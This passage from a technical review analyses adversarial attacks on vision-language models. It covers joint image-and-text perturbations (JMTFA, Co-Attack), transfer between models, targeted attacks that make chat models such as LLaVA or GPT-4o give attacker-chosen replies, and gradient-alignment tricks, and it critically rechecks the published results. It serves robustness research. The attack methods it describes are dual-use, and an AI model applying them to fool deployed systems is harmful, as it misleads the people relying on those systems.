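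A variant, JMTFA-MSE, adds a distance term to the image loss. Guan and colleagues introduced the variant because the image attack had a fairly weak effect on spatial reasoning. They say the new term measures "semantic label distance", which suggests that the loss uses the correct answer more directly and that the variant is therefore partly an answer attack.

### Success rates on VQAv2

These are the percentages of initially correct answers that JMTFA turned wrong. The smaller and larger pixel budgets are 8/255 and 14/255 for VLE, and 4/255 and 8/255 for the other models. The joint attacks may replace three words.

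| Model | One word | Two words | Three words | Image, smaller budget | Image, larger budget | Both, smaller budget | Both, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 18.69 | 34.11 | 50.95 | 55.75 | 57.98 | 81.48 | 85.52 |
| VisualBERT | 28.41 | 32.74 | 37.68 | 52.93 | 53.42 | 76.07 | 76.49 |
| LXMERT | 33.93 | 48.69 | 59.45 | 52.42 | 55.50 | 72.72 | 84.14 |
| VLE | 26.54 | 51.03 | 66.49 | 52.83 | 68.06 | 80.50 | 88.27 |

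At the larger budgets, the joint attack beats the better single-modality attack by 20 to 28 points. In retrieval attacks on ALBEF's encoder vectors, changing a word as well as the image added only about seven points. One reason for the larger gain in question answering is that the attacker can replace three words, which is about half of an average VQAv2 question (6.21 words, according to Fang, Fang and Wang in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*).

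Much of the joint attack's advantage could come from having two chances to change each answer. ViLT keeps 42.0% of its correct answers under the image attack and 49.1% under the text attack. If the two attacks worked independently, 20.6% would survive both, for a success rate of 79.4%. The measured rate is 85.5%. The same calculation gives 71.0% for VisualBERT (76.5% measured), 82.0% for LXMERT (84.1% measured) and 89.3% for VLE (88.3% measured).

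By these figures, the benefit of combining the changes is at most about six points, and there is none on VLE. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because questions vulnerable to one attack are probably more vulnerable to the other too, and that overlap would lower the success rate expected from two separate attempts.

Doubling the pixel budget raises the image attack's success rate by only 0.5 to 3.1 points on the first three models, but it raises the joint attack's rate on LXMERT by 11.4 points. On LXMERT, the larger pixel change evidently matters more when the question has changed as well. At the larger budgets, the image and joint attacks succeed most often on VLE, but its pixel budget there is 14/255. At 8/255, the image attack succeeds less often on VLE than on any other model.

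The written discussion doesn't always match the table. It gives 68.06%, the highest image-attack rate, as LXMERT's, but the table lists that rate for VLE. It also gives 80.50% as VLE's rate under the text attack, but the table lists that rate for the joint attack at the smaller pixel budget. VLE's highest text-only rate in the table is 66.49%.

The one-word attack has a similar problem. Guan and colleagues list as a limitation that BERT-Attack fails to make substitutions when it may change only one word, so the text attack brings no improvement, but the table shows one-word success rates of 19% to 34%. They also conclude from a separate test that lower-ranking words have little effect on the outcome, but for ViLT the second word adds 15.4 points and the third adds 16.8.

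Changing a single word can change a model's answer in this task. In *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied models that explain their answers. Asked why a woman is "wearing" goggles, a model answered that they protect her eyes. When the question said "using" instead, it answered "to photograph" and explained that she was using a camera. Yeh, Wu and colleagues rejected altered questions with a similarity below 0.8, a stricter filter than a limit of 0.5. Scales differ between sentence encoders, but a limit of 0.5 lets through substitutions that change the meaning considerably. In Guan and colleagues' own test, student raters scored the altered questions at only 0.42 to 0.60 out of 1 for meaning.

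The attack counts as successful whenever the model's answer no longer matches the original label, so some of the text and joint successes may not be mistakes by the model. For example, if "What colour is the car?" becomes "What colour is the bus?", a different answer may be correct.

### Which questions survive the attack

Guan and colleagues also report how many answers remain correct under the joint attack for each type of question. The last column below gives the success rate calculated from their overall accuracy and drop in accuracy, assuming that the attack corrects no wrong answers.

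| Model | Number | Colour | Yes/no | Other | Overall | Drop | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 2.10 | 1.30 | 28.30 | 3.40 | 13.10 | 57.23 | 81.4 |
| VisualBERT | 1.30 | 3.50 | 40.10 | 0.70 | 16.64 | 54.16 | 76.5 |
| VLE | 2.51 | 0.00 | 23.00 | 1.80 | 9.70 | 67.90 | 87.5 |
| LXMERT | 5.50 | 1.40 | 3.82 | 8.10 | 12.60 | 59.90 | 82.6 |

For three of the models, nearly all the answers that stay correct after the attack are to yes/no questions. Guessing would get roughly half of these questions right, so a score of 23% to 40% suggests that the attack often pushes the model to the opposite answer. Almost no answers stay correct for questions about numbers and colours, which have many possible wrong answers.

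Guan and colleagues conclude that yes/no questions are the hardest to attack and colour questions the easiest. Each claim holds for three of the four models. The exceptions are LXMERT, which gets fewer yes/no questions right than number questions, and VisualBERT, which does better on colour questions than on number questions.

LXMERT's overall accuracy is 12.60%, but its highest accuracy on any type of question is 8.10%. An average can't exceed all of its parts, so at least one of the five figures printed in LXMERT's row must be wrong, or the categories must leave out some of the questions.

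The implied success rates confirm that JMTFA's percentages are shares of initially correct answers. VisualBERT's implied rate matches the reported one almost exactly, but LXMERT's is 82.62%, whereas the main results give 84.14%. The main results also list 82.62% as the success rate of a transfer attack computed on VLE and applied to LXMERT, so the breakdown by question type may come from that experiment.

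Inputs computed on ViLT transfer to VisualBERT and fool it in 80.76% of cases, more than the 76.49% that JMTFA achieves with full access to VisualBERT. An attacker with full access could also have used the ViLT inputs, so JMTFA's rate is below the highest success rate possible within the budget.

### Spatial reasoning

Each VSR statement is either true or false, so an attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for. The pixel budget here is 8/255, and the joint attacks may again replace three words.

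| Model | Image | One word | Two words | Three words | Both | Both, JMTFA-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 38.37 | 15.90 | 26.71 | 36.77 | 59.30 | 91.90 |
| VisualBERT | 26.86 | 29.86 | 30.58 | 32.00 | 53.00 | 86.29 |
| LXMERT | 37.20 | 25.48 | 44.11 | 59.73 | 53.97 | 91.20 |

Guan and colleagues write that changing both the image and the text consistently outperforms changing only one. On ViLT and VisualBERT, it does so by about 21 percentage points. On LXMERT, however, the text attack alone succeeds in 59.73% of cases and the joint attack in only 53.97%.

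The paper also reports that text attacks are stronger than image attacks on this task. This holds for all three models only when the three-word attack is compared with the image attack at 4/255. At the larger pixel budget, it holds for VisualBERT and LXMERT, but the image attack is slightly stronger on ViLT. On VQAv2, image attacks at the larger pixel budget beat three-word attacks on every model except LXMERT. The abstract's claim that text "significantly influences" the fusion of image and text is reasonable, but these results don't show that text is the more vulnerable input in general.

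Word substitution is an especially doubtful test of spatial reasoning. Replacing "under" with "beside" may make a true statement false, and the antonym filter may not catch the change because the two words aren't antonyms. A model that then switches from "true" to "false" has answered the new statement correctly.

Changing the objective, as JMTFA-MSE does, has a larger effect than perturbing a second input. It raises the joint success rate by 32.6 points on ViLT, 33.3 on VisualBERT and 37.2 on LXMERT. In Zhang and colleagues' entailment experiments, too, aiming at the answer had a larger effect than adding an altered word. Guan and colleagues report no single-modality results for JMTFA-MSE, so their tables don't show how much of the 91.90% on ViLT an attacker could achieve by changing only the image. They show the joint attack's large lead over the image attack only for the weaker objective.

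The results also vary by spatial relation. After a JMTFA attack, VisualBERT correctly classifies 65% of the 92 statements with "under", about 4% of the 69 with "on" and none of the 63 with "in". ViLT's accuracy on the ten most frequent relations ranges from 26% to 52%. Guan and colleagues see no common pattern across the models, and with fewer than 100 statements per relation, a general explanation would be hard to establish.

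In tests on ViLT with the same data, the success rate rose with the number of PGD steps up to about 40, the number then adopted. When image and text were perturbed together, the rate peaked at 90.20%, slightly below the 91.90% in the main results for the same model and task.

### Comparison with simpler joint attacks

Guan and colleagues compared JMTFA with Co-Attack and with combinations of existing image and text attacks. The image attack was either PGD or the one-step fast gradient sign method. The text attack was either BERT-Attack or PWWS, an older method that ranks words by importance and replaces them with dictionary synonyms. The table leaves out the two combinations with the one-step image attack.

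| Model and task | PGD + PWWS | PGD + BERT-Attack | Co-Attack | JMTFA | JMTFA-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 80.69 | 78.44 | 51.05 | 85.52 | 89.02 |
| VisualBERT, VQAv2 | 67.46 | 73.10 | 69.60 | 76.49 | 70.19 |
| LXMERT, VQAv2 | 69.05 | 94.34 | 69.79 | 80.20 | 94.48 |
| VLE, VQAv2 | 80.70 | 64.43 | 68.29 | 88.27 | 95.50 |
| ViLT, VSR | 32.82 | 31.42 | 36.39 | 59.30 | 91.90 |
| VisualBERT, VSR | 25.42 | 34.86 | 27.14 | 53.00 | 90.40 |
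| LXMERT, VSR | 36.30 | 50.36 | 39.18 | 53.97 | 91.20 |

They conclude that JMTFA outperforms the combined attacks and Co-Attack, which is true in six of the seven rows. The exception is LXMERT with VQAv2, where PGD combined with BERT-Attack succeeds in 94.34% of cases and JMTFA in 80.20%. The main results give JMTFA 84.14% on the same model and task, which is still about ten points lower than the combined attack.

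The 94.34% may be a typing error, since the same combination reaches only 64% to 78% on the other three models. If it is correct, an attack without relevance scores or coordination scores only 0.14 points below the best JMTFA variant. On VisualBERT with VQAv2, JMTFA-MSE scores lower than both ordinary JMTFA and the combination of PGD and BERT-Attack.

JMTFA-MSE's VSR figures for VisualBERT also disagree, at 90.40% in this comparison and 86.29% in the main spatial results. The difference doesn't change the ranking, but together with the two LXMERT figures it suggests that the paper combines results from different runs or settings.

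Several baselines also look weaker than they should. On ViLT's spatial task, every combined baseline, including Co-Attack, scores below JMTFA's image attack alone. In four of the 14 direct comparisons, the one-step image attack beats 40-step PGD when both are paired with the same text method. On VLE with BERT-Attack, for example, the one-step attack scores 69.03% and PGD 64.43%. PGD has more chances to find a damaging change within a given budget, so these four results suggest unequal settings or poor tuning.

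Guan and colleagues state that the baselines use default settings, while JMTFA uses the strongest settings the constraints allow. Co-Attack's original defaults were a pixel budget of 2/255, ten steps and one changed word. If they kept those values, JMTFA had four times the pixel budget and steps, and three times as many changed words. In that case, the comparison can't separate the benefit of relevance scores from that of a larger budget.

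Guan and colleagues infer that models that process image and text in separate streams rely more on text, because LXMERT and VLE, which do this, are more vulnerable to two- and three-word attacks than ViLT and VisualBERT are. They also suggest that object detection makes a model more robust. VisualBERT, which uses detected objects, has the lowest success rate for joint attacks on VQAv2, but LXMERT also uses them, and its rate of 84.14% is almost as high as ViLT's 85.52%. Four models that differ in training, size and input format are too few to isolate the effect of separate streams or object detection.

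### The figures of 50% and 80%

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025) later summarized these results in *PRSM*, their study of how CLIP responds to paraphrase. They attribute to Guan and colleagues success rates of "up to 50%" for single-modality attacks and "up to 80%" for multimodal attacks.

On VQAv2, every image-only success rate is above 50%, and the highest is 68.06%. The highest text-only rate is 66.49%. JMTFA's joint attack reaches 88.27%, or 95.50% with the added distance term.

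"About 50%" and "about 80%" would be a fair summary of typical results on VQAv2. At the smaller pixel budgets, the four image-only rates average 53.5% and the four joint rates average 77.7%. The three-word text attack averages 53.6%. The words "up to" are inaccurate, however, because the attacks exceeded both figures. The figures also don't describe spatial reasoning well, because ordinary JMTFA's joint rates there are between 53% and 59% at the larger pixel budget.

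Schlegel and colleagues correctly describe the attacks as having no paraphrasing, since JMTFA only substitutes individual words.

The study also became a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robust Learning on Multimodal Neural Networks* (Guan, 2025). The chapter's title adds the word "discriminative" to describe the models, which means that they choose among given answers instead of writing their own. This makes the scope clearer, since Guan and colleagues had left models that generate text to future work.

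### Later attacks on question answering

Two later joint attacks no longer use the victim model's gradients. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, object that word swapping changes the text without coordinating those changes with the ones made to the image. They train their own surrogate, a transformer that combines an image and a question into one vector, together with a text encoder that turns the answer into another. Training moves the two vectors together when the answer is correct and apart when it belongs to a different question.

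The attack reverses this. It changes the image and the question to minimize

$$\cos\left(E_{iq}(x_i', x_q'),\; E_a(x_a)\right)$$

where $E_{iq}$ encodes the image-question pair and $E_a$ encodes the correct answer $x_a$. The pixels change step by step within 8/255, as in PGD.

To perturb the question, Ramesh Babu and colleagues assign a probability to every word in the vocabulary at each position and adjust these probabilities by gradient descent. They use Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradients pass through a random choice of words. Two further terms in the loss favour fluent questions and questions close in meaning to the original. They then sample a question from the adjusted probabilities. This method gives image and text the same objective and avoids the separate word search in Co-Attack and JMTFA.

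They report that the method outperforms earlier joint and single-modality attacks on several target models, including ViLT and InstructBLIP, which generates its answers as text. Because they compute the changes on a surrogate model, their results on ViLT aren't directly comparable with JMTFA's 85.52%, which required ViLT's own gradients.

Fang and colleagues instead estimate gradients by repeatedly querying the model under attack. They search for one image perturbation and one text perturbation that make the model give a chosen reply, such as "I am sorry", across many inputs. Most of their results are semantic similarity scores between the actual reply and the chosen one, rather than success rates.

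For "general" questions on LLaVA, an open chat model, the reply's similarity score to the target is 0.472 before any attack. Attacking only the text raises it to 0.543, attacking both inputs without joint optimization raises it to 0.710, and optimizing both together raises it to 0.854. Attacking only the image lowers it to 0.438. That figure probably understates what image attacks can do, because two image-only baselines score 0.774 and 0.804 on the same model, images and type of question.

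The text part of this attack is also hard to compare with word substitution. Fang and colleagues limit the size of the text perturbation in the model's embedding space, where a change need not correspond to any real word. An attacker who could only type a question into a chat model would have no direct way to enter such a change.

Recent work with access to the victim's weights has tended to change only the image. *The Power of Decaying Steps* perturbs the image to disturb the visual encoder and leaves the question unchanged. It describes white-box attacks on VQA as having fallen short of those on image classification, whereas JMTFA's success rates are 76% to 88%. This difference may be due to the test setup, as *The Power of Decaying Steps* uses LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, which write open-ended answers, and TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in pictures. In some tests, the prompt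 also contains the text that a character-recognition program has read from the picture, so the model has another source for the answer if the image features are wrong.

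## Why perturbing both inputs can help or backfire

Changing both the image and the text usually works better than changing only one, but Zhang and colleagues' entailment tests and the LXMERT spatial-reasoning tests each included a joint attack that did worse than a single-modality attack. Two attacks that work separately can weaken each other when combined if they push the model's features in different directions.

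### Adding two displacements

In a model with fusion layers, a changed word moves the joint representation some distance in some direction, and a changed image does the same. If these displacements have lengths a and b, and the angle between them is θ, their sum has length

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\theta}$$

The displacements of 3 and 4 units in the Co-Attack example add up to 7 units if they point the same way, 5 if they are at a right angle, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. If the angle between them is more than about 112 degrees, the sum is shorter than 4 units, so changing the image alone would move the representation further.

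The threshold angle depends on how unequal the two displacements are. It is 120 degrees when they are equal, and about 97 degrees when the text displacement is 1 unit long and the image displacement is 4. A weak text change therefore starts to do harm at a smaller angle, although it can shorten the combined displacement by at most its own length.

Zhang and colleagues call this a "1+1<1" effect and illustrate it with the ALBEF entailment example, in which altering the text undid a successful image attack.

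A longer displacement still doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. The sum is also only approximate when the attacker chooses the two perturbations independently. An image's effect on the joint representation depends on the accompanying text, so an image perturbation computed with the original caption may have a different effect once the caption changes. In Co-Attack, the attacker avoids this problem by altering the text first, then computing the image perturbation with the altered text.

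### Measured angles

Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between the image and text displacements for pairs from SNLI-VE. In the fused space, the angles for independent perturbations ranged from 0 to 180 degrees. With Co-Attack, most angles were below 90 degrees, which makes the combined displacement longer than either one alone.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle. The angles for independent perturbations range much more widely, from near 0 to near 180 degrees. This suggests that the image and the text often move the representation along the same few directions, perhaps the ones that separate the three possible answers. Nobody has tested that explanation on these data.

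Co-Attack produces smaller angles partly because its objective rewards a large total displacement, and a small angle is one way to get it. The measurements confirm that the optimization made the angles smaller, but they don't show that smaller angles caused more wrong answers. Testing that would require knowing whether the attacks with the largest angles failed most often, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

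Their test of the weight α is better evidence because it is an intervention. Removing the reward for total displacement weakened the attack. This supports the idea that coordination helps, but not that the angle is the reason, since the reward can also lengthen the image displacement or turn it in a more damaging direction. For entailment, they appear to have run this test on the model's answer scores, whereas the angles were measured on its features.

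### Why separate encoders need a large angle

An attacker targeting CLIP tries to separate the vectors of a matching image and caption, which start close together. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) defines this goal as minimizing the cosine similarity between the vectors of the altered image and altered text.

If both vectors start at about the same point, the distance between them after the attack is

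$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\theta}$$

This formula differs from the earlier one only in its minus sign, which reverses the results. Displacements of 3 and 4 leave the vectors 1 unit apart if they point in the same direction and 7 units apart if they point in opposite directions. The best angle for the attacker is therefore 180 degrees, compared with 0 degrees in the fused space. For example, if an attacker moves a dog photograph and its caption towards "cat" together, the two may still match each other.

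Zhang and colleagues found that Co-Attack shifted the angles between the encoders' displacements upward. They also measured this on SNLI-VE, where they used only ALBEF and TCL, so these measurements come from the encoders of a fused model, although the argument applies most directly to CLIP.

The gain from coordination also depends on the model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction* (2024) lists image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K for attacks computed on CLIP-CNN. On CLIP-CNN, Co-Attack raises the rate from 91.44% to 94.76%, a gain of 3.3 points, compared with the 13.5 points that Lu and colleagues measured on CLIP-ViT. When the same altered inputs are used on three other models, coordination adds less than half a point. One possible reason is that displacements that point in opposite directions in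 one model's feature space needn't do so in another's.

*One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) reports strong results without coordinating the image and text perturbations. Its attack uses one perturbation for all images and another for all texts, and the paper leaves the interaction between them to future work.

### Testing agreement directly

A more direct test is to make the two changes agree or disagree on purpose. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) did this with models that take video and sound. The attacker adds a spoken sentence, on-screen text or both, each naming a wrong answer, so these aren't feature attacks. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, on questions about what is seen or heard in a video. The target rate is the share of responses that give the wrong answer the attacker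 chose.

| What the attacker adds | Visual questions, target rate (%) | Visual questions, drop in accuracy (points) | Audio questions, target rate (%) | Audio questions, drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 24.27 | 12.85 | 34.93 | 12.14 |
| On-screen text | 50.34 | 35.21 | 46.17 | 13.20 |
| Both, same target | 83.13 | 60.25 | 83.43 | 33.54 |
| Both, different targets | 20.51 (speech), 57.59 (text) | 56.12 | 21.15 (speech), 27.05 (text) | 29.89 |

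When speech and text name the same target, the attack succeeds more often than it would if the two worked independently. Independent effects would make about 62% of answers to visual questions and 65% of answers to audio questions match the target, but the measured rates are around 83%.

When the speech and on-screen text name different wrong answers, the conflict hurts the attacker mainly if the goal is one particular wrong answer. On audio questions, each change reaches its target less often than it would alone. But accuracy still falls by 29.89 points, almost as much as when the targets agree and more than twice as much as with either change alone, so an untargeted attacker would lose little from the conflict. On visual questions, the on-screen text reaches its target more often when the speech names a different one (57.59% against 50.34%), so Chen and Ghadiyaram's summary that conflicting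 attacks are weaker is too general.

Giving both attacks the same target also helps less on newer models. On audio questions, attacks with matching targets succeed against Gemini 3.7 Flash 17.71% of the time, about the rate expected if the two attacks worked independently. On visual questions, on-screen text alone succeeds 2.60% of the time, and adding speech with the same target does not raise that rate.

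In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) tested the effect of encouraging image and text gradients to agree when attacking systems that recommend products from their pictures and descriptions. The attack alters the features of an unpopular product so that the system recommends it to more users. They found that the image and text perturbations tend to respond to different groups of users, and added a term to the attack that favors image and text gradients that point the same way. In one test, the product reached 4.111% of users without the term and 4.143% with it.

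The term made a larger difference when Xian and colleagues used it to train a more robust system. Under the same attack, the product reached 1.544% of users after training with the term and 2.451% after training without it. The researchers attribute the improvement to stronger training attacks, but the term had hardly strengthened the attack itself, so the reason is unclear.

Fang and colleagues also credit gradient alignment for part of their joint attack's success on chat models. However, their formula as printed penalizes a large product of the two gradients, which would push them towards a right angle instead of the same direction. Their results are therefore poor evidence that alignment helps.

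### Conflict within a single image perturbation

Image and text can also conflict when the attacker changes only the image. *Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies targeted attacks, which aim to make a model describe an altered picture with a caption the attacker chose. The attacker can move the picture's features towards those of the target caption, or have an image generator draw the caption and move the features towards those of the drawing. The drawing usually works better as a target, but it contains details that the caption doesn't mention, such as a particular background.

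Each target produces its own gradient for the same pixels. Huang and colleagues combined the two, with a weight of 0.7 on the image gradient and 0.3 on the text gradient, and counted a conflict whenever the angle between them exceeded 90 degrees. They tracked 200 pictures over 300 steps:

| Step | Pictures with a conflict | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 0.267 |
| 150 | 76.5% | −0.148 |
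| 299 | 83.5% | −0.204 |

The gradient conflicts are common but mild on average. A cosine of −0.204 corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees, well below the 120 degrees beyond which the sum of two equally long gradients is shorter than either one.

Their remedy is to remove the part of the image gradient $g_I$ that opposes the text gradient $g_T$. When the two conflict, the attacker replaces $g_I$ with

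$$g_I - \frac{\langle g_I, g_T\rangle}{\lVert g_T\rVert^2}\, g_T$$

When the two gradients conflict, Huang and colleagues subtract from the image gradient its projection onto the text gradient, which leaves the image gradient at a right angle to the text gradient. Otherwise, they leave the image gradient as it is. They never change the text gradient, because they treat the caption as the attacker's real goal.

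Suppose the text gradient points 5 units to the right and the image gradient points 3 to the left and 4 up. With weights of 0.3 for text and 0.7 for image, their weighted sum points 0.6 to the left and 2.8 up, slightly away from the caption. The projection removes the 3 units to the left from the image gradient, so the weighted sum then points 1.5 to the right and 2.8 up.

The method guarantees that the combined gradient never opposes the text gradient. The guarantee doesn't strictly extend to the pixel update, because the attacker then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, as in the fast gradient sign method, which can change the step's direction.

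To separate the effect of the projection from that of simply using both targets, Huang and colleagues tested four versions on GPT-4o, a commercial chat model:

| Guidance for the image perturbation | Success rate (%) | Similarity of the reply to the target caption |
|---|---|---|
| Target caption only | 74 | 55.39 |
| Target drawing only | 82 | 56.67 |
| Both, plain combination | 92 | 58.95 |
| Both, with projection | 96 | 61.01 |

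Combining the targets raises the success rate ten points above that of the better single target, and the projection adds four more. The evidence that the projection helps is weak. Every success rate in the paper is an even whole number, which is what 50 test pictures would produce, although the paper reports using 200. Four points would be two pictures out of 50 or eight out of 200, and all the experiments use one random seed. However, the similarity scores rise by about two points at each stage, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

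The cause of the conflict is uncertain. Huang and colleagues suggest that early steps establish the general content of the picture, which both targets share, while later steps copy details of the drawing that are irrelevant to the caption. But conflict could also increase without any irrelevant details. Once an attacker has improved a weighted sum of two goals as far as possible, any small step that helps one goal must harm the other, so their gradients point in opposite directions. The pixel budget makes this only roughly true here, but conflict should still increase somewhat as the optimization progresses. Repeating the attack with drawings that contain more or fewer irrelevant details would help distinguish the two explanations.

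### Are images more exposed than text?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, argue that small changes to an image should affect the probabilities of the words in a model's reply more than small changes to the text. They reason that pixels can vary almost continuously, while text consists of separate words, and that the model's attention layers mix image and text vectors.

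They checked this by adding random noise to images and replacing words in prompts with synonyms. The noise changed the output probabilities more. But the experiment doesn't establish how much noise is equivalent to one synonym, and stronger or weaker noise could have given a different result.

The theoretical part compares certified radii. A certified radius is a size of perturbation below which a proof rules out any change in the output. Wang and colleagues consider only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply and average the model's predictions over random noise. If $p_A$ is the probability of the most likely token under this noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up, the radii they compare are

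$$R_{image} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$$R_{text} = \max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\; -\frac{1}{\omega}\ln(1 - p_A + p_B)\right\}$$

σ and ω set the noise for images and text, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The paper claims that the image radius is always smaller for perturbations of "the same level", which would mean the proof protects images less.

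The formulas don't support this in general. With σ and ω both set to 1 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the text radius is larger, as claimed (1.61, against 1.28 for the image). With probabilities of 60% and 40%, which the paper also allows, the image radius is larger (0.25, against 0.22 for the text). A larger σ can also make the image radius larger at 90% and 10%. Part of the proof relies on what happens as $p_A$ approaches 100%, although the paper limits $p_A$ to 90%.

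Another step converts pixel changes into changes in the image's features. Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoder generally amplifies pixel changes, but this doesn't follow from their assumption, which only sets an upper limit: a change in the features is at most L times as large as the change in the pixels, with L at least 1. An encoder that halved every change would also satisfy the assumption with L = 2.

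Even a correct comparison would only show which input has the weaker guarantee. A small certified radius means the method can guarantee robustness only to small perturbations, and an attack just outside that radius may still fail.

The starting idea may still be right, since an attacker can adjust pixels far more finely than words. Testing it would require varying how finely the attacker can adjust one input while keeping the perturbation size comparable. Fang and colleagues come close, because their text perturbation isn't limited to real words. It still had only a small effect when used alone, which suggests that the discrete nature of words isn't the whole explanation. But their image and text budgets have no common scale either, so the small effect could also reflect a tighter limit on the text.

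## Experiments that move an attack from one model to another

An attack with full access to a model's weights shows that the model has a weakness, but not that other models share it. The pixel changes are computed from that model's gradients, so the same altered image may not affect a model with different weights. A transfer test checks whether it does. Transfer tests are also closer to practice, since few attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool.

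Lu and colleagues describe their work as the first study of how attacks transfer between vision-language models. They computed attacks on ALBEF, TCL, CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN and tried each attack on the other three models. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 2/255 and change one word. Unless stated otherwise, the retrieval rates below are for finding a caption for a Flickr30K image at R@1, as a share of the cases the model got right before the attack.

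### The stronger modality changes

These are the results for Co-Attack computed on ALBEF, split by what the attacker changes:

| Victim | Image | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF (full access) | 75.50 | 9.18 | 77.16 |
| TCL | 4.64 | 9.38 | 15.21 |
| CLIP-ViT | 7.24 | 20.98 | 23.60 |
| CLIP-CNN | 10.09 | 22.48 | 25.12 |

When the attack is crafted on ALBEF and tested on the same model, the altered image succeeds about eight times as often as the altered text. When the attack is moved to TCL, the text succeeds twice as often as the image, and on CLIP-ViT nearly three times as often. The other surrogates show the same pattern, with the text succeeding more often than the image in all twelve pairs of different models.

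Changing both the image and the text still succeeds more often than changing either one in all twelve pairs of models, as Lu and colleagues conclude. The gain over changing text alone can be small: adding an altered image computed on ALBEF raises the success rate by only 2.6 percentage points on both versions of CLIP. When the attacker chooses the two changes independently, changing text alone occasionally succeeds slightly more often than changing both, for example 33.46% against 33.33% when the attack moves from TCL to CLIP-CNN.

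Lu and colleagues also report the independent attacks on the encoders' summary vectors, for every surrogate. Arranging those figures by victim shows what each modality gains from full access:

| Victim | Text, computed on the victim | Text, computed on the other three | Image, computed on the victim | Image, computed on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 11.57 | 8.86 to 11.89 | 52.45 | 2.09 to 6.15 |
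| TCL | 14.54 | 11.80 to 12.64 | 77.87 | 3.06 to 4.85 |
| CLIP-ViT | 28.34 | 27.12 to 29.69 | 70.92 | 1.10 to 8.96 |
| CLIP-CNN | 30.40 | 30.40 to 33.46 | 86.46 | 5.36 to 10.34 |

The success rate of the text attack depends little on which model the attacker used to choose the substituted word. Substitutions chosen on TCL fool CLIP-ViT slightly more often than those chosen on CLIP-ViT itself. The text attack loses little when moved to another model, largely because full access to the target model added almost nothing to its success rate. Full access helps the image attack a great deal, but nearly all of that gain disappears on transfer.

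This also explains why Lu and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from ALBEF and TCL to CLIP than in the opposite direction. The independent joint attack succeeds in 31.17% of cases from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT and in 9.59% the other way. The text attack alone succeeds in 29.33% and 9.59%, respectively. Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from how easily each victim model loses a correct ranking when a word changes, regardless of which model chose the word.

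### Why words travel better than pixels

One likely reason is that an attacker has far more ways to alter an image than a caption. Lu and colleagues let BERT suggest ten substitutes per word, so a twelve-word caption has at most 120 altered versions. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the attacker can adjust each one using the surrogate's gradient. With so many values to adjust, PGD can find a perturbation that affects the surrogate but no other model.

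Standard methods for improving transfer show the same trade-off. Lu and colleagues added momentum to Co-Attack, so that each step also follows the average of earlier gradients. The attack's success rate rose from 15.21% to 25.40% on TCL but fell from 77.16% to 64.86% on ALBEF, the surrogate.

A second reason is that a changed word may alter the caption's meaning. If "a man with a guitar" becomes "a man with a violin", every competent model should score the caption as a worse match for the picture. The attack then transfers because the models all respond correctly, so some of its successes aren't model errors. The near-constant success rates of text attacks across surrogates fit this explanation, but they would also fit a shared weakness in how the models process captions. Testing randomly chosen substitutes would help distinguish these explanations, but Lu and colleagues' tables include no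 such control.

Transfer between the two versions of CLIP is close to a control for image attacks. Images perturbed using CLIP-CNN made CLIP-ViT lose only 1.10% of its correct answers, so a change of 2/255 that isn't suited to the victim model has almost no effect. This result is also evidence against image size as the main cause of weak transfer. Lu and colleagues had to shrink images made for ALBEF before CLIP could use them, which may blur the perturbation, but images needed no resizing between the two versions of CLIP.

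The reversal also depends on the pixel budget and the method. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, report results for the same simple attacks with a budget of 8/255. From ALBEF to TCL, the image attack succeeds in 24.47% of cases and the text attack in 12.21%, so the image attack is stronger again. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, the text attack remains stronger, at 29.61% against 10.95%. Lu and colleagues' own improved attack produces the same pattern without a larger budget. On TCL, its image part succeeds in 21.18% of cases and its text part in 12.64%, while on CLIP-ViT the figures are 10.92% and 27.24%.

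When attacks are transferred between closely related models such as ALBEF and TCL, a stronger image attack can succeed more often than the text attack. Between ALBEF-type models and CLIP, neither change was enough for the image attack to do so.

### The other correct captions

Lu and colleagues trace many transfer failures to Co-Attack pushing a picture away from only one of its five correct captions. On the surrogate model, this usually moves the picture away from the other four as well. The victim model arranges its vectors differently, so it may still rank one of those four first.

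To measure this, they took pictures that matched none of their captions on ALBEF after the attack, and counted how many matched one of the other captions on the victim:

| Attack on ALBEF | No match on ALBEF | Of these, match another caption on TCL | On CLIP-ViT | On CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, independently | 74.60 | 46.78 | 41.69 | 41.82 |
| Co-Attack | 80.60 | 50.50 | 40.82 | 42.93 |
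| SGA | 97.20 | 28.91 | 34.67 | 38.58 |

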